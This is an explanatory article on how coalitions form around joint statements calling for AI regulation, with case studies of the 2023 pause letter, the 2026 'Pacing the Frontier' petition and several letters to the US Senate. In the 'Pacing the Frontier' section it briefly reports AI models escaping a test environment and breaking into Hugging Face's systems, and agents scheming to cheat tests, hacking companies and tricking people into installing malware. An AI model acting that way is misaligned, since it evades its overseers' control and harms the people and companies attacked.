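# Organisational signing of public statements calling for AI regulation: what it signals and how such coalitions form

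## What a joint public statement on AI regulation is

A joint statement is a public text that calls for a policy and is signed by several organisations or people. Since 2023, research institutes, charities, trade unions, companies and campaign groups have signed many such texts about artificial intelligence, most often to ask a government to regulate it. Open letters, declarations, petitions and coalition letters all count as joint statements here.

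A recent American letter has most of the usual parts of a joint statement. On 16 September 2026, twenty organisations and five individuals wrote to the majority and minority leaders of the US Senate, John Thune and Chuck Schumer, and to the senators they lead. The non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) signed and published the letter, which lists three demands for any federal law on AI: government, not the companies, should set binding and enforceable safety standards for advanced AI; developers should have to submit their models to independent evaluation; and Congress should set a floor, leaving the states free to regulate more strictly. The signatories were therefore opposing *preemption*, a federal law overriding state laws on the same subject. *The request* is what the signatories of a joint statement ask a government, legislature or company to do. Here it was the three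 demands, which the signatories called a minimum. They added that whistleblower protections and child-safety rules for chatbots deserved attention, but did not make them conditions.

The letter cites no bill number and refers broadly to "any AI regulatory framework", but it came two days after *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that Thune and fellow senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill. The bill would place a duty of care on AI developers, let the government block the release of unsafe models and override state AI laws. The negotiators had published no text and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests. The letter's demands on evaluation and state law therefore concerned points still under negotiation, and Thune, one of its two named addressees, was one of the negotiators.

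The twenty organisations do quite different kinds of work. Encode AI, the Secure AI Project and the Future of Life Institute work on the risks of AI, and FAR.AI does technical safety research. Consumer Reports and Public Citizen are consumer groups, Common Cause and Issue One campaign for democratic reform, Common Sense Media works on children and media, and the Institute for Family Studies works on marriage and family life. No AI company or trade union signed. Three of the names include the word "Action", among them the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. These are *action arms*, sister organisations of charities that are allowed to lobby far more than the charities are and usually fall in the US tax category 501(c)(4). The Center for AI Safety signed an appeal to the world's governments in 2025, but its action arm signed the letter to the Senate, probably because of lobbying law.

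### The forms a joint statement takes

A declaration of principles sets out how its signatories think AI should develop, and often has no particular addressee. One example is the Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026, which has 34 principles under five themes, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026). An open letter may name an addressee, but its authors write it for the press and the public, and they commonly let anyone add a signature after publication.

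A coalition letter to legislators has named recipients, and most of its signatories are organisations. Groups on every side of the argument write such letters. In January 2026 a coalition that included Americans for Prosperity (2026), a free-market campaign group, asked Congress to temporarily preempt state AI laws, to give itself time to write a national framework. Some letters concern a single text. In Check My Ads' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), a group of organisations urged congressional leaders to reject that discussion draft, while conceding that parts of it were worth passing separately.

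The signatories of an employee petition work for the companies at issue and may be addressing their own employer. In February 2026 more than 200 employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter in solidarity with Anthropic, a rival developer, over limits on military and surveillance uses of AI, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). By 10 March the letter had close to 900 signatories, and Fortune (2026) described it as urging the two companies' leaders to refuse government requests for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous lethal targeting. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) in July addressed the US government instead.

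These forms overlap a good deal. Elected officials write joint letters too, and the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* of 2025 reads like an open letter, addresses governments and has both people and organisations as signatories.

### Who does what

The *convener* is the person or body that starts a joint statement, controls its text and invites others to sign. The conveners of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* are two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society. At the launch, a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, was a third co-organiser, and twenty partner organisations supported the three organisers.

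The conveners of a joint statement do not always sign it. In 2025 state lawmakers from all fifty states wrote to Congress against a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI regulation. The announcement, *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*, names Brandon Guffey, a Republican from South Carolina, and Liz Larson, a Democrat from South Dakota, as the lead signatories. Only legislators signed the letter, but the announcement credits several advocacy groups with organising the effort, including Encode, Common Sense and Americans for Responsible Innovation.

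Someone other than the signatories may help draft a statement. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told reporters that his company had helped shape the language of the July employee petition, which individual employees signed.

First signatories agree to sign before publication, and the convener uses their names to attract attention and more signatures. The Global Call for AI Red Lines featured these signatories in the title of its 2025 launch release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement*.

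The funder pays for the convener's staff and publicity. When the Future of Life Institute published its call for a pause in AI training in 2023, *AI Researchers, Executives Call for Pause on Training New Systems* (Hendrix, 2023) noted that Elon Musk funded and advised the institute. Musk also signed the letter. His involvement helps explain how the letter came to exist, but it is much weaker evidence of why any particular professor signed it.

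### In whose name a person signs

An *organisational signature* is an organisation's name, added to a statement by someone with the authority to commit the organisation. A person who signs *in a personal capacity* commits nobody else, and any employer listed beside their name only identifies them. The September letter to the Senate lists organisations and individuals under separate headings. Malo Bourgon is listed as an individual with the words "Machine Intelligence Research Institute", but the institute is not listed among the organisations. FAR.AI signed as an organisation.

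On a long list, it is easy to mistake an individual's signature for their employer's endorsement. The conveners of the red lines call offer separate forms for individuals and organisations, and their staff review each submission before publication. The individual signatories include Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jason Clinton, chief information security officer of Anthropic. Neither company has signed as an organisation, although the Chinese developer Z.ai has.

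Sometimes one kind of support follows the other. The July petition began with individual employees. A day after publication, the blogger Zvi reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it as companies.

Organisations that sign often announce it themselves, which leaves little doubt about who has made the commitment. The Federation of American Scientists (2024) announced that it had signed a letter to the Senate Commerce Committee in July 2024. Fifty groups signed the letter, which asked Congress to give the US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute a statutory basis. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, led the letter together with the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association.

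### Joint statements among other kinds of advocacy

*Policy advocacy* is any effort to influence public policy, including research, public argument and meetings. *Lobbying* is the part of policy advocacy that a given law regulates or requires people to disclose. The boundary differs between the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, and a joint statement may or may not count as lobbying. The table compares joint statements with the main alternatives, though individual cases vary.

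| Form | Who speaks | To whom | How specific | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint statement | Many organisations or people together | Legislators, governments, companies or the public | Usually a few general demands | Low for each signatory, higher for the convener |
| Research report | One institute or its named authors | Officials, experts, journalists | High, with evidence | Often months of staff time |
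| Consultation response | Usually one organisation | The public body that asked | High, in answer to set questions | Days or weeks of staff time |
| Testimony | One expert or representative | A legislative committee | Depends on the members' questions | Preparation, and the risk of hostile questioning |
| Private meeting | A few people from one organisation | An official or legislator | As specific as both sides wish | Little money, but it takes access |
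| Paid lobbying | A professional on behalf of a client | Legislators, officials and their staff | Down to the wording of a clause | Fees or salaries, and often registration |

Groups were trying to influence AI policy in several ways at once in Washington in September 2026. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) described a letter in which more than two dozen advocates, from left and right, asked the White House to release its voluntary AI security framework. The non-profit Protect Democracy went to court for the same document. OpenAI published its policy position and emailed congressional offices urging them to pass safety legislation. Senator Bernie Sanders was arranging a closed briefing at which the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and two others would speak to lawmakers. The letter probably took the least effort from the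 people taking part, and unlike an email from one company, it could show agreement across political camps. A private conversation leaves more room for detail, since nobody has to find wording that two dozen groups will accept.

Conveners also combine these forms. Three weeks after the date on its pause letter, the Future of Life Institute published an accompanying paper of policy recommendations. In 2026, in the same month as the Pro-Human declaration, it began an $8 million advertising campaign in five states, Dawn reported.

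### From the pause letter to the letters of 2026

Scientists had signed appeals about dangerous technology long before AI. Scientists on the American atomic bomb project produced two in 1945, the Franck Report and the Szilárd petition. The issue of the *Future of Life Institute Newsletter* that announced the pause letter to subscribers also carried an item on both appeals (Akhil, 2023).

The best-known joint statement on AI is the pause letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium only if the companies could not arrange the pause quickly. Regulation appears further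 down the letter, where the signatories said developers should help policymakers establish dedicated regulatory authorities, tracking of large pools of computing power, auditing, and liability for harm caused by AI.

*Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (Kahn, 2023) reported over 1,100 signatures on the letter on the morning of 29 March. The Future of Life Institute's page now shows 31,810, so the great majority of signatories signed after the letter was already famous. Two months later the Center for AI Safety published a single sentence on the risk of extinction from AI, signed by leading researchers and company heads. In October 2023 the institute and the youth group Encode Justice moved closer to legislation with a joint letter calling for three specific US policies.

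Many of the 2025 statements responded to proposals for federal preemption of state AI laws. The lawmakers' letter against the ten-year freeze was one of many, and the Senate rejected the freeze by 99 votes to 1. By November, President Trump had endorsed the idea again and its supporters were trying to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to Senator Markey's office, which urged Democrats to oppose it. Americans for Responsible Innovation then publicised a letter from 280 state lawmakers in 43 states (176 Democrats, 103 Republicans and one independent).

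The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* was published on 22 September 2025, during the UN General Assembly. More than 200 prominent individuals and 70 organisations had signed it by then, and those numbers have since passed 300 and 90. The signatories urge governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 on red lines for AI, meaning uses and behaviours too dangerous to permit under any circumstances, with robust enforcement. The conveners give examples, such as AI control of nuclear launches and systems that replicate themselves without authorisation, but they say the campaign endorses no specific red line and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats. This presumably made it easier for so many different people to sign.

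The conveners' own timetable is also less ambitious than the agreement they request. They propose that by the end of 2026 either a General Assembly resolution should invite negotiations or a group of willing states should launch them. Six months into the campaign, they reported contacts with diplomats from over twenty countries and six workshops in five countries. In the same autumn that the campaign began, the Future of Life Institute released a Statement on Superintelligence, which has 134,015 signatures. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely.

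Most of the 2026 letters were more closely tied to lawmaking. In February, three weeks before the Google and OpenAI employees wrote to their employers, a coalition letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged the same two Senate leaders not to preempt state AI laws broadly. Its signatories compared preemption to Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from much liability for what their users post. Willison (2026) recorded 1,324 names on the July employee petition by early August. Some appeals were still addressed to companies. In September, according to the Office of Senator Wiener, the state legislators who had written the first AI safety laws called on the leading developers to reach an agreement among themselves immediately, while governments caught up.

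### The rules in force in December 2026

The United States has no federal statute that sets binding safety standards for the most advanced models. Congress has three serious proposals before it: the MONITOR Act, the FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would preempt stronger state laws (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 4 December 2026). A White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. The states have gone further. California and New York passed safety laws for advanced models in 2025, Illinois now requires third-party safety auditors, and California has added laws on independent verification and the registration of AI auditors that take effect over the next few years.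 The European Union has a general law, the AI Act, and most of its rules have applied since 2 August 2026. It prohibits nine practices, including AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, which was added this month (European Commission, *AI Act*). But a 2026 amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. Those rules will apply from December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2028 to AI built into regulated products (European Parliament, *AI Act* briefing).

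## Writing the text and choosing what to ask for

A convener who wants more from governments than these rules provide has to choose how much more to ask for, and that choice largely determines who signs. Each signatory has to be willing to defend every claim in the text, so if the drafter adds a forecast or a remedy, the people who doubt it drop out. Softer wording brings some of them back, but legislators then learn less about what the signatories want.

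In *Making legible that many experts think we are not on track*, Ishual and colleagues describe their private effort to collect signatures from AI safety researchers for a short call to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly every mental task. Some researchers agreed with the call but declined to sign, objecting that a term was ambiguous, that the text left out their own main concern, or that it contained no mechanism for lifting the ban. The organisers replied that nearly everyone prefers their own wording, and that a text with everyone's additions would be too long for the public to remember. They conceded that a researcher whose views the statement misdescribes has a good reason not to sign.

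### *Pacing the Frontier*, clause by clause

The petition *Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July 2026, shortly after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The petition's central word, "pacing", came from inside the industry. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote after OpenAI dismissed them, credits Jasmine Wang with coining it. Anthropic had also argued in June that the world lacked the tools to pace AI development deliberately, according to Nolan's (2026) *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

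The text runs to about 150 words, mostly reasons, with a single request at the end. It opens by saying that AI could help create a much better future, but that this "is not guaranteed". Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety non-profit, found that far too mild. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reproduces and answers his line-by-line critique. Soares wrote that experts disagree over whether AI has a 2–20% chance of destroying civilisation or a chance above 90%. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he argued, someone would close it at once, and the engineers would look bad if they began a joint statement by praising the better commutes. Zvi, who endorsed the petition, agreed that the opening sentence was its softest.

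In the main factual claim, which comes next, the signatories report that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. They then say themselves that there is "a real risk" that AI abilities will grow faster than people can understand or control. An engineer who doubts that automation is close can still sign, because the statement attributes that forecast to the companies. Soares called this passage solid, but it doesn't mention extinction or the Hugging Face break-in. The state legislators who appealed to the developers in September were more concrete. New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) begins with reports of AI agents that schemed to cheat tests, hacked companies and tried to trick people into installing malicious software. It would presumably have been harder to get a thousand employees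 to sign a passage like that, because it would have described an accident at a competitor or at their own employer.

The statement then gives its reason for acting, which is that society "may need the option to buy time" so that people can deal with "emerging risks", build better security and oversee AI more strictly. Soares accepted "may need" as the kind of concession usually needed to get signatures. He objected more to "emerging risks", because he thought readers would think of models that break out of test environments today, while a signatory might mean machines that multiply until they crush humanity. Zvi agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate but thought it was correct, since it let people sign without endorsing a particular view of the danger. Soares also thought that security measures and oversight would be futile against self-improving superintelligence, and that naming them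 made the problem look manageable. Zvi read them as necessary steps that nobody had called sufficient.

The drafters also anticipated two objections, writing that every company and country is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to pace AI development across the whole frontier. Critics still raised both points immediately. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quoted the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky, who said the companies "could just stop", and the economist Christian Catalini, who asked why China would wait if American laboratories paced themselves.

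The petition's request follows a short phrase about building on existing work to monitor model releases. Soares read this phrase as the companies trying to look as if they had matters under control. Zvi read it as a pitch to the White House, which would find it easier to extend a policy it already had. Zvi's reading fits the circumstances better, because the Trump administration had spent the previous two months restricting frontier models and selectively allowing their release. Nolan suggested that this may be why the petition's language was careful and slightly vague.

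The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. A government could do all of this without slowing development. The word "pace" leaves further room for interpretation, since it can mean anything from a slight slowdown to a standstill. "Pause" is more specific because a pause has a beginning and usually a length, and since 2023 people have associated the word with the Future of Life Institute's letter. Soares called "pace" a weasel word, while Zvi considered it one of the drafters' best decisions.

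Soares proposed a blunter sentence, saying that society may need "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Zvi also preferred that version, but thought "stop" would have cost many signatures. He thinks the petition lies on the Pareto frontier between how much a text contains and who will sign it, meaning that the drafters could not have said more without losing people. This is an informed guess, and testing it would require the rejected drafts or a survey of the signatories. Some evidence supports him on the word "stop". Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the many signatories he had talked to did not want a pause, and one OpenAI signatory wrote publicly of not being in favour of stopping. The mild opening is harder to defend in this way, because Zvi gave no example of anyone who would have refused a franker one.

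Once a vague request is public, other people decide what it means. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, spent about a week turning the word into policy and arrived at four options:

- a compulsory temporary pause on improving frontier models;
- minimum shares of computing power, for example 70% for serving outside users and 25% for safety work that companies publish;
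- a rule that companies may automate AI research only with older models, perhaps ones that finished training at least nine months earlier;
- a legal ceiling on risk, which outside assessors would enforce.

An employee who signed partly because the petition avoided the word "pause" soon saw others propose a pause under the name of pacing. In September, Amodei (2026), a signatory, used the same vocabulary to make a stronger demand, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the improvement of their models now. Despite the petition's careful wording, a hostile reader, Justin Wang (2026), described it in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* as a call on the government to slow AI development.

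### From shared concern to exact legal text

The best-known statement that makes no request is the single sentence the Center for AI Safety published in May 2023. Its signatories hold that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*. The pause letter, published two months earlier, had put off some experts who shared its signatories' worry but disagreed with their remedy. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told the New York Times that he wanted to avoid such disagreement and did not want to push a "menu of 30 potential interventions", as reported in techyes' *Ai risk warning 22 word statement google deepmind openai*. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the center's statement, according to *Statement on AI Extinction*.

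The sentence commits its signatories to very little. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* pointed out that it leaves open what the risks are, how severe they are, how to reduce them and who should do it. Sam Altman of OpenAI signed it although he had threatened to leave Europe over the planned AI Act, a threat he then partly withdrew. A policymaker told Ishual that the sentence did not clearly signal support for international cooperation, and Ishual thought it could be read as experts asking for more funding. But Ishual still found it useful in conversation two years later, and a text without a policy request does not go out of date when a bill fails.

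The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 makes a specific demand. It calls for a prohibition that would be lifted only once scientists broadly agree that development will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, invited the chief executives of all the leading American AI companies to sign. He reported in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* that none did, though several had signed the one-sentence statement of 2023. An employee of a leading company told Tegmark that only fear for his career kept him from signing.

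The stronger request attracted different signatories. In *Signing the Statement on Superintelligence*, a couple who had held off on earlier appeals for a pause explain why they signed this one. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* described the more than 50,000 signatories as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety, including religious leaders and public figures from left and right. Strengthening a request therefore changes who joins the coalition but does not necessarily make it smaller.

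A softer clause does not always win over the people it is meant for. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Zvi describes an argument about the two conditions between Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who had signed. Ball said he would have kept quiet if the signatories had simply rejected superintelligence for ever. The demand for proof of safety worried him because he did not see how existing research could continue under it. This surprised Kokotajlo, who had assumed that the drafters added the conditions as a concession to people like Ball. Zvi doubted that Ball would have kept quiet. Ishual and colleagues had the reverse problem when researchers declined to sign their text because it had no such clause. Nine months later Ball, by then at OpenAI, signed *Pacing the Frontier*. He wrote that he did not know whether a slowdown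 would be necessary, but that there had to be a plan for one.

Signatories of the 2025 statement disagree about how much it would prohibit. Zvi thought that if its critics were right that superintelligence is far off, it would barely affect AI development for several years. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban. Tegmark defended the loose terms by comparison with child labour, arguing that people rightly demanded a ban before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that restrictions on child labour are far easier to put into practice.

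A statement can ask for something as specific as keeping one legal provision. In the European Disability Forum's *A call to EU legislators*, 60 signatories asked the EU institutions to keep Article 49(2) of the AI Act, which obliges companies to register certain systems that they have themselves judged not to be high-risk. Anyone can check the outcome of such a request. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* reported that the final deal kept the duty to register but reduced the information companies must supply.

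| Text | What the signatories request | What the wording gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement, 2023 | No policy, only that the risk be a priority | Signatories who disagree about remedies, and a long useful life | It fits almost any policy |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | Preparation for a possible slowdown | Company leaders and staff, including some who oppose a slowdown now | Others decide what "pace" means |
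| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | A prohibition until two conditions are met | A clear position, and public figures from left and right | The heads of the leading American developers |
| Letter on Article 49(2) | That legislators keep one provision | An outcome that anyone can check | Most people outside the field, and its use once legislators have decided |

The scale measures how specific a request is, and a specific request need not be a strong one. A worldwide prohibition is a much bigger demand than a public register, but the signatories who called for the prohibition did not define its terms.

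Strong requests can also cause trouble for people who never made them. Zvi declined to sign the pause letter in 2023 but was glad at first that it existed. He now thinks that was a mistake, because for years opponents have used the letter to mock anyone who warns about advanced AI, including people who never wanted a pause. This may be partly why he valued the word "pace" so highly.

### One demand at four strengths

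The same choice arises within a single demand, such as independent testing of advanced models. The four wordings below are invented examples, and the predictions about who would leave are guesses.

1. Independent experts should test advanced AI models.
2. The government should fund a public body to test advanced AI models, and developers should give it access voluntarily.
3. The law should require developers of the most advanced models to hire independent auditors, who check each year whether the developer follows its own safety plan.
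4. Congress should pass a named bill under which a federal agency licenses the auditors, the auditors judge whether a developer's safety measures are adequate, and the agency may block a release if they are not.

Almost any organisation could sign the first version, including developers that already pay outside testers. A few campaign groups would refuse because they want development of such models to stop and don't want to imply that testing makes it acceptable.

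Free-market groups would probably leave over the second version, since they tend to oppose new public bodies. Some consumer groups might leave too, for fear that legislators would treat voluntary access as a substitute for law.

The third version would probably lose most developers and their trade associations, because a legal duty brings costs and possible penalties. It might win back the consumer groups and add some trade unions. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, an Illinois law, SB 315, provides for audits of this kind, which check whether a company follows its own safety framework. The proposed federal Great American AI Act would add a licensing regime and have auditors judge whether the company's measures are adequate, but in the draft that Transformer discussed, companies would not have to follow the auditors' advice. The fourth wording goes further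 than both the Illinois law and the federal proposal.

Many of the organisations that leave at the fourth step would still support testing. A research institute that evaluates models might earn money from the new requirement, so its signature would look self-interested. A charity would have to consider whether supporting a named bill counts as lobbying. A university centre may have no lawyer to check the clauses. Some organisations would like the audits but object to other parts of the bill, much like the coalition that opposed the Great American AI Act. The convener could publish the third version as the joint statement and let willing organisations write separately about the bill.

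### Who may edit, and what else signatories are answerable for

A statement is easier to change before anyone has signed it because, as Ishual and colleagues point out, any later change means asking every earlier signatory to confirm that they still agree. A commenter on their post thought they should instead ask the most important researchers what they would be willing to sign before writing the statement. The commenter believed, from memory rather than a documented account, that the Center for AI Safety had worked this way in 2023.

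Usually a few early participants can change the wording, and everyone else can only accept or refuse it. OpenAI was evidently among the few for *Pacing the Frontier*, since Altman says it helped shape the language. Soares imagined that every company's communications team had fought over the wording. A convener can prevent a good deal of resentment by telling people whether they are being invited to edit the text or only to sign it. It also helps to name one person who decides between conflicting edits and to set a date after which the text won't change. If someone finds a serious error after that date, the safest course is to stop collecting names and ask everyone again whether they will sign.

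Comments let signatories who accept the request express reservations without reopening the text. The *Pacing the Frontier* site displays 76 comments separately from the statement, with a notice that they are personal and do not necessarily represent any company's views. Journalists may still quote the most vivid comment as if it summed up the statement. The Next Web correctly explained that the signatories were not asking anyone to slow down now, but it ended its article with one OpenAI researcher's comment that "we must coordinate to slow down the race" and described this as the letter's central point. A convener who allows comments should at least decide in advance whether to display only some of them, and how to choose which ones.

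It is harder to tell whether signatories endorse the explanatory pages, because conveners often write or revise them after people have signed. In principle, a signatory has agreed only to the statement itself, unless the invitation included the explanations, but readers do not always see this distinction. For instance, the definition of superintelligence is in a separate paragraph of context above the Statement on Superintelligence, but one signatory, Jeffrey Ladish, cited it as the letter's own. The Future of Life Institute's press release also presented the hope that AI tools will help people flourish as part of the statement, although the sentence that people signed does not mention this.

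An organisation should therefore ask to see the questions and answers before it signs, and ask whether the convener may change them later. The convener can send them with the statement when inviting organisations to sign, and can state on the explanatory page that the answers are the convener's own and that signatories have endorsed only the statement.

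## Recruiting, verifying and disclosing who stands behind a statement

Once the text is settled, the convener recruits signatories, usually starting with a core group of organisations that already trust one another, then adding a few early signatories whose names will persuade others. After that, the convener needs people with contacts in other camps, often called *brokers*, to take the invitation to groups that would ignore it from a stranger. The convener sets a deadline, checks the names and publishes the statement.

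A model published by the sociologist Mark Granovetter in 1978 helps explain why early names matter so much. In it, each person joins a collective act once a certain number of others, the person's threshold, have joined. Suppose a hundred organisations are considering a statement. One will sign an empty list, another will sign once there is one name, another once there are two, and so on up to the last, which needs ninety-nine. All hundred end up signing. But if the organisation that needed one name needs two instead, the first organisation signs and nobody follows, even though opinions across the group are almost the same as before.

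Real organisations also care who else has signed. A teachers' union may care far more about one other union's signature than about those of forty AI safety groups. If recruitment stalls, the convener should find out whose signature the next group is waiting for before softening the text.

The deadline also affects who signs. Three days is enough for a campaign group whose director can approve a statement in an afternoon, but not for a union whose executive committee meets once a month. A convener who wants unions, churches or universities to sign has to invite them earlier than everyone else. Sometimes legislators effectively set the date, as with the September 2026 letter to the Senate leaders, which was useful only while the senators were still negotiating. A short deadline also leaves invited groups little time to find out who is behind the invitation.

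### Why groups join, and what it costs them

Many groups agree with a public statement but never sign it, so shared aims alone don't explain who joins a coalition. In a 1997 study, the political scientist Marie Hojnacki examined how American interest groups choose between joining an alliance and working alone. Groups were more likely to join when they faced strong organised opponents. They were less likely to join when their interest in the issue was narrow, presumably because they would have to give up too much of what they wanted to reach a common position.

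In *Lobbying Makes (Strange) Bedfellows* (2018), Jan Beyers and Iskander De Bruycker examined when lobbyists in the European Union form coalitions and when those coalitions mix different types of interest. They interviewed lobbyists who had worked on a sample of EU legislative proposals. The characteristics of the organisations mattered, and so did the circumstances of the proposal, including how much conflict and media coverage it attracted. The proposals covered many subjects other than AI, so the study is only a rough guide here, but it suggests that a convener's success depends partly on timing.

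American AI letters fit this picture fairly well. The proposals for federal preemption, for instance, were a common threat to state legislators, child-safety groups and AI safety groups. Earlier cooperation seems to matter too. At least four of the twenty organisations that signed the September letter to the Senate also endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which came out six months earlier: the Future of Life Institute, Public Citizen, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies. Working on the declaration may have made the later letter easier to organise, or the four may have agreed all along.

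Organisations that join a coalition spend staff time on drafts and board approvals, accept wording they would not have chosen, and share the reputation of the other signatories. They can also face compromises long after signing. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* describes groups concerned with catastrophic risk as a very junior partner in the wider movement against AI companies. It cites the analyst Anton Leicht, who expects environmental and labour groups to win when priorities conflict because they have bigger lobbies and constituencies. Faiz Shakir, an adviser to Senator Bernie Sanders, had recently accused established AI safety groups of "coziness around AI development". A safety group may reach a much larger audience by signing with such allies, but they may no longer mention its main concern when they support a bill.

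### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 brought together groups that rarely sign anything together. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute helped coordinate it, according to Dawn. Its website lists 42 endorsing organisations, including the institute (*The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, 2026). Dawn also reported many individual endorsers, including the conservative media figures Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, the former presidential candidate Ralph Nader, and the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio.

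Dawn's report does not cover who drafted the 34 principles or how the participants settled their disagreements. The declaration's content gives some idea of why each camp could accept it, though the last column of the table is inference.

| Camp | Some of the endorsers | What probably attracted them |
|---|---|---|
| Trade unions | AFL-CIO Tech Institute, American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA | Opposition to replacing workers, and compulsory labels on AI-generated content |
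| Faith and family groups | Congress of Christian Leaders, G20 Interfaith Forum Association, Institute for Family Studies | Protection of human experience, and a ban on legal personhood for AI |
| Parents' and child-safety groups | Parents RISE!, Heat Initiative | Criminal liability for executives whose products cause serious harm |
| AI safety groups | ControlAI, Pause AI | Keeping humans in charge |
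| Consumer and democracy groups | Public Citizen, Common Cause, Protect Democracy | Corporate accountability, and limits on concentrated power |
| Conservative media figures | Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, as individuals | Human agency and liberty, and distrust of large technology companies |

The declaration attracted signatories despite its length, probably because each camp got the principles it cared about most and tolerated the others. That is easier with general principles than with clauses of a bill. The actors' union loses little by opposing legal personhood for AI, and a church loses little by supporting labels on synthetic video. The coalition would come under strain if legislators offered to enact five of the principles and drop the rest.

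Tegmark also gave the camps a common opponent. He described the present course as a "race to replace", in which a few very powerful companies openly plan to build superintelligence that could do every human job. A teacher worried about her work, a pastor worried about human dignity and a researcher worried about extinction can all oppose this without agreeing on which danger is worst.

The website shows the endorsers' logos without dates or any record of who introduced whom, so it is unclear who recruited the other signatories. The Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders could each have introduced the convener to other religious and conservative groups, and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, which belongs to the largest American union federation, could have done the same with unions.

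Endorsers also exposed themselves to criticism from some of the convener's opponents. Dawn noted that prominent people in Silicon Valley and the White House dismiss the Future of Life Institute's work as doomerism that would help China. Union leaders who had never expressed a view on extinction might now have to answer that charge.

The similarly named Pro-Human AI Coalition is a separate body, which could cause confusion. It is a standing alliance of more than 50 organisations, with its own chief executive and continuing work on policy, messaging and technical design. Its co-founders include Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute and Frank McCourt of Project Liberty, whose institutes both endorsed the declaration. Endorsing a declaration commits an organisation to a text, while joining a standing coalition may also associate it with positions the coalition has yet to take, so a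 group should be clear about which it is doing.

### Checking the names

Even a well-organised list leaves small doubts about who is on it. Common Cause and its California branch appear separately among the declaration's 42 organisations. The website labels one logo "Economic Security Project", but the image's filename refers to Economic Security Project Action, that group's action arm. This may only be an image error, but a convener should record each signatory's exact legal name and ask which logo to use.

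The Future of Life Institute's pause letter of March 2023 attracted false signatures because anyone could enter a name on the online form. The list soon included Xi Jinping, the president of China, and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, who said publicly that he had not signed and disagreed with the letter's premise. The institute removed false names and temporarily stopped displaying new signatures while its checks caught up. It told readers that it had directly verified the signatures near the top of the list.

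The false names were a tiny share of the total, but they gave critics an easy reason to doubt the rest. Checking only the famous names would have prevented most of the embarrassment, since the press rarely reports on fake signatures from unknown people, but the total would still have been unreliable. A convener who publishes a large signature count should therefore say which names were checked and how.

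Google and OpenAI employees published the letter *We Will Not Be Divided* in February 2026. Readers mainly wanted to know whether the signatories worked at the two companies, so the organisers verified their employment. They also accepted anonymous signatures, since signatories had reason to worry about what their employers would think. Such a signature is anonymous to the public, but the people who verify it still know, at least briefly, who signed.

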